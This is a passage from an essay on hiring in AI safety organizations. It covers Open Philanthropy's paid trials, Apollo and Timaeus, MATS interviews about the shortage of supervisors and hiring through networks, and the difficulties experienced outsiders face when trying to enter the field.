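Open Philanthropy combined paid tests with long trials several years before most of these organizations existed. Like many new research groups, the funder was hiring people for work it had not yet clearly defined. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes the round, which opened in February 2018. Candidates went through a CV screen, three paid remote work tests and an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a three-month in-person trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus a fifth applicant who had done so well on the tests that a trial seemed unnecessary.

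Open Philanthropy gave trialists a salary, health insurance and help with housing and moving. Anyone who didn't get an offer received three months' severance pay, which removed much of the risk of leaving a job for a trial. But the process was expensive, because Open Philanthropy paid for 36 months of trial work to hire four people, or nine months per hire. If the other eight trialists all took severance, the total was 60 months of pay, or 15 per hire.

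In most cases, Open Philanthropy's hiring committee couldn't tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that it could get a good idea in less than four to six weeks. This was partly because Open Philanthropy had done little of this work before, so it had no finished examples to show people. Trialists also found the programme more stressful than the organizers had realized, and they weren't sure how Open Philanthropy would evaluate their projects.

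This casts some doubt on how much a two-day trial can reveal about open-ended research. But other groups may not need a three-month trial, since Open Philanthropy was still working out what the job was and might have judged people faster with a clearer job description and better training materials. A month after Muehlhauser wrote, Karnofsky (2019) said in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organization would probably try out far fewer people in future and design a trial for each.

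The work tests also had problems. Open Philanthropy adapted some from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. Muehlhauser considered these fair and reliable but less relevant to the job. A new test, which simulated evaluating a possible grant, was more relevant but may have favored people who already knew particular ideas. Arcadia's question about research gaps carries the same risk. The Alignment Research Center instead gives candidates for theoretical research roles three hours of mathematics and computer-science puzzles, followed by a short call and a day on site. The puzzles require less knowledge of the field's debates but are less like the daily work.

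Muehlhauser also reported how the strongest candidates had heard about the job.

| Group | People | Came through several existing contacts | Might not have applied without encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores on work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to a trial | 17 | at least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | at least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 top scorers came from cold outreach, although Open Philanthropy had emailed university departments and contacted people from underrepresented groups. This may be weaker evidence for hiring through networks than it looks, because Muehlhauser didn't say what share of all applicants came through them. If that share was also 90%, people from the network did no better than anyone else. A test that rewards familiarity with the community's ideas would also favour people who had heard them most often.

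The last column is more useful to a founder. Muehlhauser estimates that three of the five hires might never have applied without encouragement, which supports SaferAI's view that an employer who only advertises will miss good people.

Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, which Muehlhauser took as a sign that Open Philanthropy may have lost fewer good candidates to its demanding process than it had feared. But that percentage is of everyone who sent in a form, so withdrawals by a few finalists would barely change it. Only 12 of the 17 people invited to the trial took part. The figure also excludes people who read about a three-month trial and decided not to apply.

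More than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs and seemed to share the mission. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the applicants Open Philanthropy rejected could have excelled there. The organization offered to put some of them in touch with other employers. Nobody has published a systematic comparison of how the rejected applicants did, so the number of good people the process missed is unknown.

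One suggestion on the Effective Altruism Forum is to let a few randomly chosen rejected applicants through to the next round and see how they do. A small employer would learn slowly from this. If 10% of the people it rejects are good enough, five random picks have only a 41% chance of including at least one.

### Hobbhahn's claim that good people go unused

Muehlhauser's main conclusion was that plenty of strong people wanted to work at Open Philanthropy, but that it couldn't assess or use most of them. Marius Hobbhahn made a similar claim about AI safety in 2023, shortly after founding Apollo Research. He wrote that many more applicants met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire, and that its applicants alone would probably be enough to start a handful of new organizations.

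Hobbhahn guessed that there were two to twenty times as many hireable people as places. The lower figure counts people who could make a meaningful contribution within a month of starting, and the higher figure counts people who could do so within six months if they had decent mentoring. For every 100 places, that would be 200 people who were nearly ready and another 1,800 who needed months of mentoring. Hiring most of the surplus therefore depends on supervision capacity, which Hobbhahn agreed was a huge bottleneck. He thought many fairly junior people would already make good mentors because they had managed people elsewhere or had good research intuitions.

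The impressions behind his guess may also include the same people several times. If 200 good candidates each apply to ten employers, the employers receive 2,000 good applications in total, and each employer may conclude that the field has a lot of unused talent.

Hobbhahn was also more confident about interviews than Draganov. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, he estimated that he had conducted 70 to 100 interviews that year, and was surprised by how well he could judge people in a short time. He thought it very hard to fake being a good machine-learning engineer for 60 minutes. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Open Philanthropy's experience, because an experienced engineer knows what a competent answer about machine learning sounds like, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff had no finished example of the work they wanted.

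He considered the job market mostly meritocratic, partly because of his own rejections in 2022. He often knew the person who got the job instead and could see that they were a better fit. But he probably shared many of the employers' standards. He was also comparing himself with people he already knew from a small community, so he would rarely have heard about capable outsiders whom employers rejected based on their CVs.

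A commenter who selects people for MATS disagreed with Hobbhahn's claim that a rejection without an interview basically means the applicant isn't ready yet. The commenter had screened many CVs, found the process very noisy, and thought it easy to favour people with recognizable credentials. Applicants for the commenter's MATS places do a ten-hour task, which reveals far more than a CV does, and many of those accepted look mediocre on paper.

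### What Apollo and Timaeus reported later

Apollo Research (2024) said in its first annual report that it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months. New employees could usually contribute to its main projects within one or two weeks. They evidently belonged to Hobbhahn's smaller group, who needed little further training. Hobbhahn had called it a luxury that AI safety employers could hire people who contribute almost at once, when other industries expect to spend months training new staff. Most of the time and money for that training had come from the applicants and from programmes such as MATS.

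Apollo had plenty of good applicants but couldn't hire some of those it most wanted. Because its funding was uncertain, it couldn't match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough, and some took jobs in industry. Its leaders also spent much more time on fundraising than they had expected. METR now advertises salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs, which few new organizations could afford.

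Hiring managers told BlueDot Impact that they struggled most to find people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently. This shortage can exist alongside a surplus of junior applicants. For example, a group with two experienced researchers may have to turn away twenty promising graduates while it spends months looking for a third researcher who could supervise them.

Apollo also regretted not appointing official advisers sooner. It consulted experts informally for its first nine months, and later concluded that advisers with a defined role give more detailed feedback. By April 2024 it had three and met them regularly. Advisers are probably the cheapest way for a new group to get experienced judgement, though they can't replace someone who sees junior staff every day.

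The public record for Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, consists mainly of job advertisements. When it launched in 2023, it had just hired several research assistants. For 2025, it advertised full-time posts for research leads, scientists and engineers at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. By early 2026, it offered researchers and engineers contracts at $50 to $100 an hour, according to its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles*. An hourly contract can work like a trial, since either side can usually end it more easily than a permanent job.

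In another advertisement, with a first deadline in April 2026, Timaeus expected applicants to have some familiarity with its research agenda but not to know the underlying theory in depth. Familiarity is a much weaker requirement than agreement with the agenda. But advertisements describe the people an employer hopes to find, and the people it hires may be quite different.

### How cautious to be, and what a mis-hire costs

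Another Open Philanthropy team later decided that it had hired too cautiously. The longtermist movement-building team funded projects that helped people move into work on the long-term future, including AI safety. By the end of 2021 it had only four members, who had committed about $60 million that year. In *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Zabel (2022) listed slow hiring among her mistakes as the team's leader. She wished she had hired more people sooner, accepted less certainty that each would suit the work, and been more willing to part ways with those who didn't. She admitted that she had been slow partly to avoid hires that might leave both sides unhappy.

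When a reader asked whether other organizations should draw the same lesson, Zabel replied that her team had been unusually cautious even for the EA community, and that she generally tells inexperienced leaders to be more careful. She said founders often give a difficult question to someone new without a plan for training them, and assume the work will get done because it is now somebody's job. She believed this caused many of the project failures she saw.

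She thought bolder hiring made more sense when the work is well defined, easy to evaluate, quick to show results and possible to learn elsewhere. It also helps if the manager is experienced, can do the work themselves and is emotionally prepared to dismiss someone. A first-time founder hiring for an untested research agenda meets few of these conditions. An accountant's job meets most of them, so the same founder could reasonably be bold in hiring for operations but cautious in hiring for research.

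Her point about parting ways matters a lot for how high the hiring bar should be. Suppose a good hire adds one unit of value a month for two years, while a mis-hire subtracts one unit a month until they leave. If the employer lets a mis-hire go after three months, hiring is better than leaving the post empty whenever the chance of success is above 11%. If the employer waits a year, the chance has to be above 33%. This simple calculation leaves out the chance that a better candidate will turn up and the harm to the person who loses the job.

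The clearest description of a specific mis-hire comes from outside AI safety. A commenter on *How to Hire a Team* wrote that their first ever hire, at a start-up, was a terrible mistake. They kept the person on and tried to fix the problem because they feared that firing someone so early would damage morale, but later thought the delay had made things worse. They did not estimate how much money or time they lost.

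No AI safety founder quoted here describes an individual mis-hire in that much detail. In a team of eight, everyone would know whom the founder meant, so founders may leave such cases out of decency. But the omission also makes the hiring look better than it probably was. Founders whose organizations failed have less reason to write about their methods, and those who do write are often still recruiting. The Arcadia post ends with two vacancies, Zabel was hiring for several roles, and Conjecture advertised jobs in its retrospective. Apollo asked for more funding in its annual report. A founder who is recruiting or raising money can safely admit to starting too late or choosing an overambitious project, but would find it harder to admit that two of the last five hires had gone badly.

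### Researchers first, or someone to run the organization?

Founders also disagree about whom to hire first. The operations specialist who wrote about year-one mistakes argues that new groups tend to hire for the most visible gap, but that the most valuable hire for a founder who is a researcher is often someone who takes over operations so the founder can return to research.

Duleba also recommends starting with a generalist, but only if the founder can't avoid hiring. She would first look for a solution that needs less labour, then use contractors, and then hire one very capable person to manage the contractors. She would build a team only after that, and keep it as small as possible. She thinks almost all of the burden of having an employee is the time it takes to manage them.

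She adds that the difficulty of coordinating grows faster than the team does. A team of seven contains 21 possible pairs of colleagues and a team of fifteen contains 105, so the number of pairs grew fivefold when Apollo roughly doubled its staff. Most pairs in a research group don't need to coordinate every week, so the amount of coordination needed surely grew by less than that.

Duleba thinks that a team of six can absorb one or two newcomers fairly easily, but that nobody can predict what a team of three will become after adding seven. Arcadia took on seven researchers at once. Its co-director Erin Robertson had reduced this risk somewhat, because she had run LASR Labs, a research programme that takes people in cohorts, for several years, and she and Draganov planned the team's culture before anyone arrived. Robertson wrote that it was too early to claim the culture was good. Commenting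 on Duleba's guide, someone who hires researchers disagreed with some of its core advice for research roles but didn't explain why.

Hobbhahn thought operations mattered little for a handful of people trying out an idea for six months, but that good operations staff make a huge difference once a group commits itself. Before founding Apollo, he worried that such people would be hard to find, but he changed his mind after starting it. New groups can also use a fiscal sponsor, an existing organization that takes them in and handles much of their administration.

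Several groups hired technical staff first. While METR was still a new team at ARC, it advertised for a generalist researcher and a web engineer. Apollo Research advertised for its first full-time legal employee about two and a half years after it began. Arcadia hired its researchers first, then looked for a senior generalist to help build and run the team and someone to handle communications and operations. But Arcadia Impact already existed and had a co-director, so the researchers didn't have to set up an organization from scratch.

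Whether to hire for operations or research first probably depends on how much administration the founder does. Suppose a founder spends two days a week on it. If an operations hire takes over all of that work but needs half a day of management, the founder gains 1.5 days for research. A junior researcher adds five days of work but takes one day of the founder's time. The operations hire is then the better choice if a day of the founder's research is worth more than two of the junior's. If a host organization already does most of the administration, an operations hire would save the founder little time, so the founder should hire the researcher.

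A research manager fills a different need, because someone who runs payroll well may not be able to tell a junior researcher that an experiment is pointless. Such managers are scarce. *AI safety undervalues founders* suggests this is partly because research roles often bring higher status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, which gives potential founders good reason to stay in research. METR gives its staff a budget for management coaching, which may help researchers who have to learn to manage. In the comments on the essay, its writer agreed that strong researchers should found research groups, but suggested pairing them with people who are good at operations. Two founders who divide the work this way can hire a researcher first, and the founder who supervises that researcher does not also have to handle the administration.

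## Interviews with hiring managers on references and supervision

In early 2024 and again in the last quarter of 2025, MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed employers across the field about the people they need. The later interviews suggest that organizations may hire through their networks because they have too few people to supervise newcomers, even if nobody there prefers insiders.

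### How MATS chose its interviewees

yams, Jones and colleagues, the first of whom writes under a forum username, published the earlier study in May 2024 as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and others. They promised anonymity and attributed no view to any person or employer. Instead, they published what they called a distilled consensus, limited to what their team thought valuable and responsible to share. Readers therefore can't tell how many interviewees held a view or who disagreed.

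John Teichman conducted the 23 later interviews and wrote the report for MATS. He spoke mainly to founders, hiring managers, and team and programme leads. MATS picked the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, so the sample probably leans towards employers it already knew. Teichman calls the report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and he doesn't specify how many organizations he means by "some organizations". Because one person asked the questions and interpreted the answers, his expectations could have influenced both. Each study also covers technical research much more than governance.

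MATS has a stake in the answers because it supplies candidates to these employers. By its own figures, it has trained 446 fellows over four years, and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Both reports end with a request for donations, and MATS benefits from a finding that employers depend on fellowships. But some findings are unflattering. Employers said that a three-month fellowship project often fails to show whether someone can work alone, and that AI companies fill many engineering posts from their existing staff, which puts fellows at a disadvantage. MATS had no obvious reason to exaggerate these points, so they deserve somewhat more trust.

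### How a shortage of supervisors leads to network hiring

The later report attributes network hiring to a shortage of senior researchers, which limits supervision capacity even when there is money to hire more people. An organization that can't spare time for training looks for people who need almost no supervision, and it has little room for error in choosing them. According to MATS, employers therefore rely most on having worked with the candidate themselves, or on a calibrated reference from a colleague they trust. They consider this better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships become a hiring channel because a mentor watches each fellow for months and can then give such a reference.

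A simple example shows how this could shut out strangers without any preference for insiders. Suppose that 20% of candidates can work nearly independently, and that the share is the same inside and outside the employer's network. The employer's information about strangers, from CVs and a work test, classifies them correctly 70% of the time. For people with a calibrated reference, it is right 90% of the time. If a stranger looks independent, the chance that they really are is

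(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 37%.

For someone with a reference, the same calculation gives about 69%.

Whether a 37% chance of independence is high enough depends on how much damage a mistake does. If an independent hire adds one unit of value and a dependent one takes up other people's time worth c units, hiring makes sense when the chance of independence is above c / (1 + c). For an organization with plenty of supervisors, c might be 0.4. The bar is then 29%, and the organization would hire promising people from both groups. When supervisors are scarce, c might be 1.5. The bar rises to 60%, and the employer rejects every stranger, including those who are just as able as the insiders it hires. The numbers are invented, but the result requires only that employers know more about insiders and that mistakes do a lot of damage.

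The same example suggests that more supervisors would lower the bar and a better test would help strangers clear it, although the test would have to be right about 86% of the time to bring them to 60%. Without either change, the pattern tends to continue because the people who get hired become the next trusted referees.

Another explanation, from a commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, is that recruiters are inexperienced. In this account, staff take on hiring because somebody has to, and they have no written standard for a good candidate. Their lack of confidence makes them avoid risk and favour people they already know. More supervisors wouldn't fix that, but training the recruiters might. MATS also found that some larger, established organizations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them.

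The shortage also doesn't explain everything employers do. An employer worried about supervision has good reason to ask a former colleague whether a candidate can plan an experiment alone, but much less reason to ask the candidate which community events they have attended.

### What employers say and whom they choose

Interviews record what employers say they look for, but they can't show whom those employers hired, how they first heard of those people or how well the hires later performed. An employer could sincerely say that references matter most and still choose people mainly by their degrees. Even if references do decide who gets the job, they may not identify the best people.

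MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares applicants by the kind of referee they named, though MATS was selecting fellows, not employees. Of those with a referee in the AI or machine-learning industry, 10.2% received a ranking in the third stage of selection, compared with 8.3% of those without one. Of those with a referee in an industry unrelated to AI, 4.4% received a ranking, compared with 9.2% of those without one. Among applicants for empirical research who reached that stage, having a referee at an AI safety organization was the strongest reference-related predictor of a ranking.

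So connections within the field seem to help people get into the fellowship that later provides them with a reference. This doesn't establish favouritism, because applicants who know someone at a safety organization may have done more relevant work, and the referral experiments on oDesk showed that a referrer can know useful things that a CV leaves out. To test for favouritism, MATS would need to compare the referees applicants had with how those applicants later performed. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* attempts this, but only one cohort had data on both.

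Outcomes after the fellowship are even harder to study. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but warns that the survey was voluntary and that the replies are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people. Someone who left the field after a year of rejections is less likely to have answered.

### The size at which managers become scarce

In a 2024 study, yams and colleagues sorted the people employers want into three types, though they stress that few people fit only one. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and produce new research directions. Iterators, such as Neel Nanda, are strong experimentalists who quickly test one idea after another, usually within an existing agenda. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful in it, but are best at communicating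 and at managing people and projects.

| Employer | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |

Small organizations had little use for more connectors, since most had formed around one connector's ideas and needed people to test those ideas. One interviewee complained about the many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Small organizations also saw little need for amplifiers, because they were short of money and their founders usually had the necessary people skills. They developed a strong need for amplifiers as they approached 20 staff.

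This suggests that the lack of managers becomes a problem between 10 and 20 people. In a comment under the study, yams estimated that one manager lets an organization add five to ten iterators. A founder who managed everyone alone would reach the limit at 6 to 11 people, and two founders at 12 to 22, including the founders. Both estimates are generous, because founders also do research and raise money. By 2023 Conjecture had reached the size at which the interviewees said they needed help.

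Founders probably need to start looking for a manager before they notice they need one. At Apollo Research's early pace of roughly one new person a month, a group that takes six months to find a manager would have to start looking at 14 people to have one by 20. The interviews may also understate the need at very small organizations, since largely the founders themselves judged that they had enough management skill.

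The ranking of iterators above amplifiers is also easy to misread, because an employer may want more iterators but be unable to use most of them until it has amplifiers to manage them. One interviewee, for example, might want 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers and one or two connectors. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that management was the team's most important open role. The team had found it hard to fill because it wanted someone who had managed people, had research or engineering experience, and was enthusiastic about its agenda.

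Each added requirement makes the pool of candidates smaller. Several growing organizations had compromised by looking mainly for people skills and leaving research vision to their existing leaders, because they had noticed that people with strong vision tended to be worse at collaborating. The study found that amplifiers are in good supply outside AI safety, and that organizations often succeed in hiring ones with little exposure to the field. If so, management roles are among the better ones for a founder to fill with outsiders.

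However, an outside manager can relieve only part of the shortage, because managing researchers well is different from judging their research questions. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and worked on both studies, made a similar distinction in an interview with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*. He separated amplifiers from research leads and mentors, and compared amplifiers to technical programme managers at software companies. The 2024 study is mostly about a lack of amplifiers, and the 2025 report is mostly about a lack of senior researchers who can mentor. *Advice for budding research managers* warns that the title "research manager" means different things in different places, so two employers who report a shortage of research managers may be looking for different people.

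Another limit of asking existing employers is that their needs may differ from the field's. One commenter compared asking them how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organization with an agenda seldom needs a second person to invent one, but the field may still need people who could start new organizations. The study covers that need only briefly, by design.

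### Three-month fellowships and four-week trials

The employers in the later study disagreed about how long they need to watch a candidate. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials run purely to identify people worth hiring. These would produce less research but let an employer screen four to five times as many candidates.

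Three four-week trials fit into a twelve-week fellowship, so the shorter length would account for only part of that gain. The rest would perhaps come from giving each candidate less help, but MATS doesn't explain the estimate.

The two formats would measure different abilities. In four weeks, an employer can see how fast someone learns the team's code, whether their experiments are careful and how they respond to criticism. That is useful for hiring an iterator to work on someone else's agenda. Independence takes longer to judge, because the researcher has to choose a question, find out that the first approach doesn't work and decide whether to continue. One round of this can easily take more than a month. Similarly, Open Philanthropy usually couldn't tell who suited its loosely defined research job until two months into a trial.

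A longer project may not be enough to show whether a fellow can work independently. A fellow who meets a good mentor every week for six months may look independent because the mentor catches each bad idea early. An employer would learn more about what the fellow can do alone if the mentor stepped back for the last month of a three-month project than if the project ran longer.

In the selection model from earlier, an employer that watches five people for three months and judges them with a validity of 0.60 gets roughly as good a hire as one that runs four-week trials with 20 to 25 people and a validity of only 0.36 or 0.37. Shorter trials could be better even if they were much less accurate. But if the employer needs to predict independence, and four weeks reveal almost nothing about it, the employer gains almost nothing from seeing 25 people. It would also have to introduce all 25 to the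 work, which takes supervision it is short of.

### Would a standard mentor evaluation open the network?

Employers also told MATS that ordinary academic recommendations are of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". The report proposes that each fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence. Research taste here means the ability to pick promising questions, scope them sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance.

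Parts of this system already exist. MATS's *Summer 2025* told applicants that their referees would be sent a form with MATS's own questions and wouldn't need to write letters. Mentors also score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. The proposed evaluation would also cover independence, which employers say they most need to know about. However, a longer form doesn't guarantee more information. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* sets out to check whether the existing scores reflect four separate qualities or one overall impression. If mentors give fellows they like high marks for everything, employers would learn just as much from a single score.

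MATS staff already act as informal referees. Kidd told Haimes that employers frequently ask MATS whom to hire, and that MATS recommends fellows partly based on a research plan they submit midway through the programme. A written evaluation would make this information available to employers who don't know anyone at MATS. It would also help fellows whose mentors are little known or have few friends among employers.

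The proposal to replace some private recommendations with a form would be fairer to fellows, but it would not help people who never got a fellowship place. Kidd puts MATS's acceptance rate at about 7% and describes its selection as a "chain of trust", in which expert advisers help choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. If employers then rely on the mentors' evaluations, people already in the field will have made all three decisions, and a fellowship place will be closer to an entry requirement.

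*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests extending the idea to recommendation letters that one fellowship passes to another. This would save programmes from reviewing the same promising person twice, but the writer suspects that only the largest programmes could make it normal. It would also make the first programme's decision matter more, because applicants with a letter would be considered faster everywhere else, while those it narrowly rejected would have to start again without one.

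Mentors' ratings are hard to calibrate because an employer has to see many ratings from the same mentor to learn how generous that mentor is. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so a mentor rates just over one fellow per cohort on average. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and at that rate an average mentor would take almost three years to rate ten fellows. Until then, an employer can't easily tell whether a high rating reflects an excellent fellow or a generous mentor. Asking mentors to rank a fellow against everyone they have supervised, including at university or in industry, would help a little.

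A standard reference form would do more to open the network if people outside fellowships could use it. A manager at a software company could answer the same questions about an engineer's independence and give examples. Employers would trust these answers less at first, but they could compare them with how the people they hired performed.

### Whether the shortage continued into 2026

Later publications report much the same shortage. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says the field lacks executives, especially people who have managed and expanded a team of 30 or more. It adds that a research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. The article is only partly independent of MATS's studies, because it reports a conversation with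 Kidd and doesn't name the other leaders it says agree.

Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of hiring evidence and reached a similar conclusion about senior researchers and research managers. Zurek warns that most of the review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, so several publications that agree may reflect the views of one well-placed observer and a few others. Some of the little outside support comes from BlueDot Impact's conversations with hiring managers, who struggled to find people able to lead work independently. Zurek found no systematic data on whether there is a shortage of leaders for organizations, and notes that one could be hard to see. When a group can't find a director, one of its researchers may take the job out of duty, which leaves no vacancy to count.

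Job advertisements provide evidence that doesn't depend on interviews. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June. Only about four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. A shortage of supervisors could explain this, but senior jobs might also appear more often because they stay vacant longest. The count leaves out jobs that employers fill privately through their networks.

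The number of juniors keeps growing. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 2025 estimate of roughly 1,100 people working full-time in the whole field. Some will complete more than one. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which examined over 600 profiles from nine programmes, found that more than 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. If even 500 people found jobs and each manager could take on five to ten, employers would need another 50 to 100 managers.

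AI tools may not reduce that need. Employers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding agents because they notice and correct bad designs, while juniors often accept the output and produce code that someone has to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. There is little evidence that such forecasts are reliable. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs didn't consistently agree, and when a reader asked how well the earlier report had held up, the reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked.

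MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 programme, which might eventually produce more managers. Other fellowships hire research managers on contracts of about three months. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* recommends these posts to researchers who have done some work in the field but haven't yet found a full-time job. The writer had managed six research groups in one such programme over the winter of 2025–26. If many researchers follow this advice, junior researchers who are still looking for full-time jobs will supervise some of the new fellows.

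## What applicants and outside professionals report

Hiring managers say they rely on trusted references because they have too few supervisors to risk a mistake, but applicants mostly see a long process followed by an unexplained rejection. The fullest recent account of the applicants' side is *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article that reports on 25 new interviews. Eighteen were with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field, and seven were with leaders of organizations and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as government, law, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people described the move into AI safety as the most complicated career change of their lives.

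### Who came forward

Most of the 18 professionals came through the authors' earlier article, which argued from seven interviews and one written reply that outsiders had no dependable way into operations and management jobs except a personal connection. The article also asked readers to describe their own attempts, successful or not. The group probably leans toward people who were frustrated by their search, since they had a reason to respond and people who found a job quickly probably never read the article.

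The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does. Nine candidates, half of this group, said they didn't know which signals employers value, but the share among all experienced applicants could be much lower. The authors also didn't separate people who had found jobs from people still looking, so it isn't clear whether the successful ones had a different experience. Both authors were trying to enter the field themselves, at their own expense, and acknowledged that this made them more inclined to see barriers.

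There is also a bias in the other direction, because applicants who still want a job in a field this small have good reason to keep complaints to themselves. One interviewee admitted to holding back criticism of an organization that might later act as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers.

### Hundreds of applications for posts that stay empty

One employer received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Reported reading times ranged from 30 seconds per CV to about five minutes per candidate, so reading them all once would take between six and 56 hours. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage. If half of them could have done the job, the employer turned away nine capable people for every one it hired. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* makes a similar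 point about posts with 300 to 500 applicants. Some people who narrowly miss out eventually give up and take jobs in other fields.

Posts also stay empty for months, which is harder to explain. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports anecdotally that many operations and field-building jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. For senior operations posts, employers want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but they mostly find juniors who are committed or experienced people who aren't.

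Hiring managers also told the interviewers that many applications are unreliable. AI tools make it easy to apply, and some applicants submit CVs that match the job description too closely to be believable. One recruiter had calls with people who couldn't talk about the experience listed on their CVs. Unreliable applications hurt honest outsiders most, because an employer that stops trusting written applications will rely even more on candidates it can ask others about.

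One organization's experience supports employers who insist on trials. It reported that candidates with impressive operations CVs had been "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and showing independent judgement. Similarly, Hunt (2021), who managed recruitment at Open Philanthropy, reports in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* that impressive CVs were surprisingly bad at predicting work test scores there.

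These reports make it harder to judge the professionals' complaint that employers undervalue long experience. Some experienced people may be worse at the job than their CVs suggest, but a badly designed test can also produce low scores. One interviewee described a work test that assessed different skills from those in the job advertisement. Eight accounts in the article describe interviewers who were still learning to assess work outside research, including some who relied heavily on AI-generated questions.

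### Does knowing the vocabulary show agenda fit?

Five of the hiring-side interviewees said their own values screening covered event attendance, programme participation and fluency in the field's vocabulary. People acquire all three mainly by spending time in the community. Three organizations had difficulty interpreting credentials from elsewhere.

Some hiring criteria were too vague for candidates to act on. An interviewee who matches candidates with jobs had to screen people for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, but nobody had defined these. A product manager with ten years' experience was told to show initiative by building something, but couldn't find anyone who knew what kind of project would count. The product manager pointed out that people who are that self-directed may not be looking for a job. Khvostov, commenting as an outsider, suggested that many strong people have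 the skill and motivation but don't know how to turn their past work into proof that an AI safety employer would recognize.

Employers can also misread a background they think they understand. A public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, much of it in government, commented that several people had told her former government staff were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety, though in her own job she often had to design programmes for completely new problems with too little information.

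A simple example shows why screening for familiarity can seem to work. Suppose 100 insiders and 300 outsiders apply for a post, and 60% of the insiders and 30% of the outsiders care about the mission. Whether or not they care, 95% of the insiders and 10% of the outsiders know the vocabulary.

| | Applicants | Committed | Pass the screen | Committed and pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 100 | 60 | 95 | 57 |
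| Outsiders | 300 | 90 | 30 | 9 |
| Total | 400 | 150 | 125 | 66 |

In this invented example, the screen rejects 84 of the 150 committed applicants, nearly all of them outsiders. An employer who looked only at the people it interviewed would still think the questions worked, because the screen raises the share of committed candidates from 38% to 53%. The questions separate insiders from outsiders, but within each group they don't distinguish committed applicants from the rest. The screen would reject fewer committed applicants if outsiders who cared about AI risk tended to learn the vocabulary before applying.

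The best argument for such questions is that some jobs require familiarity with the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that a field-builder, who might choose which researchers to train or advise donors on which groups to fund, needs a detailed picture of the field that nobody can get from a reading group. The review also says that employers can usually hire for finance or legal work from outside the field. A commenter on *Struggling to Transition into an EA-Aligned Job* thinks it very reasonable for EA organizations to concentrate on people with a record of successful high-impact work in the skill they need. That is easier to justify than selecting for vocabulary, because a record of good work is evidence of ability as well as interest.

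People disagree about how quickly a newcomer can learn the context. In the first round of interviews, several people on the employers' side thought that a competent senior professional could learn it in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and within weeks that person had learned enough to make a large difference. Interviewees disagreed about research managers, and one thought that even a strong project manager would struggle in that role without a research background.

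An employer that needs this knowledge can test for it directly. It could ask candidates for a field-building post which kinds of researcher the field lacks and why, instead of which conferences they have attended. A well-prepared outsider could answer this better than an insider who had only attended social events.

Judging commitment requires different evidence. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move while supporting families. Leaving such a job is much harder to fake than fluency, though not everyone can afford to do it. Some employers in the first round thought that, given the field's salaries, applying at all was a meaningful sign of commitment.

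### The cost of proving commitment

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes such sacrifices in detail. Marais, a freelance web designer, became worried about AI in late 2025 and began volunteering for two organizations. She ran user research and redesigned an events page for one, and rebuilt the whole website for the other. She also took a course, had two career-advice calls and attended a conference in London. She treated her paid work as a side project for six months. People kept telling her that the field needed her skills, but when she wrote in June 2026 she had promising leads and no contract.

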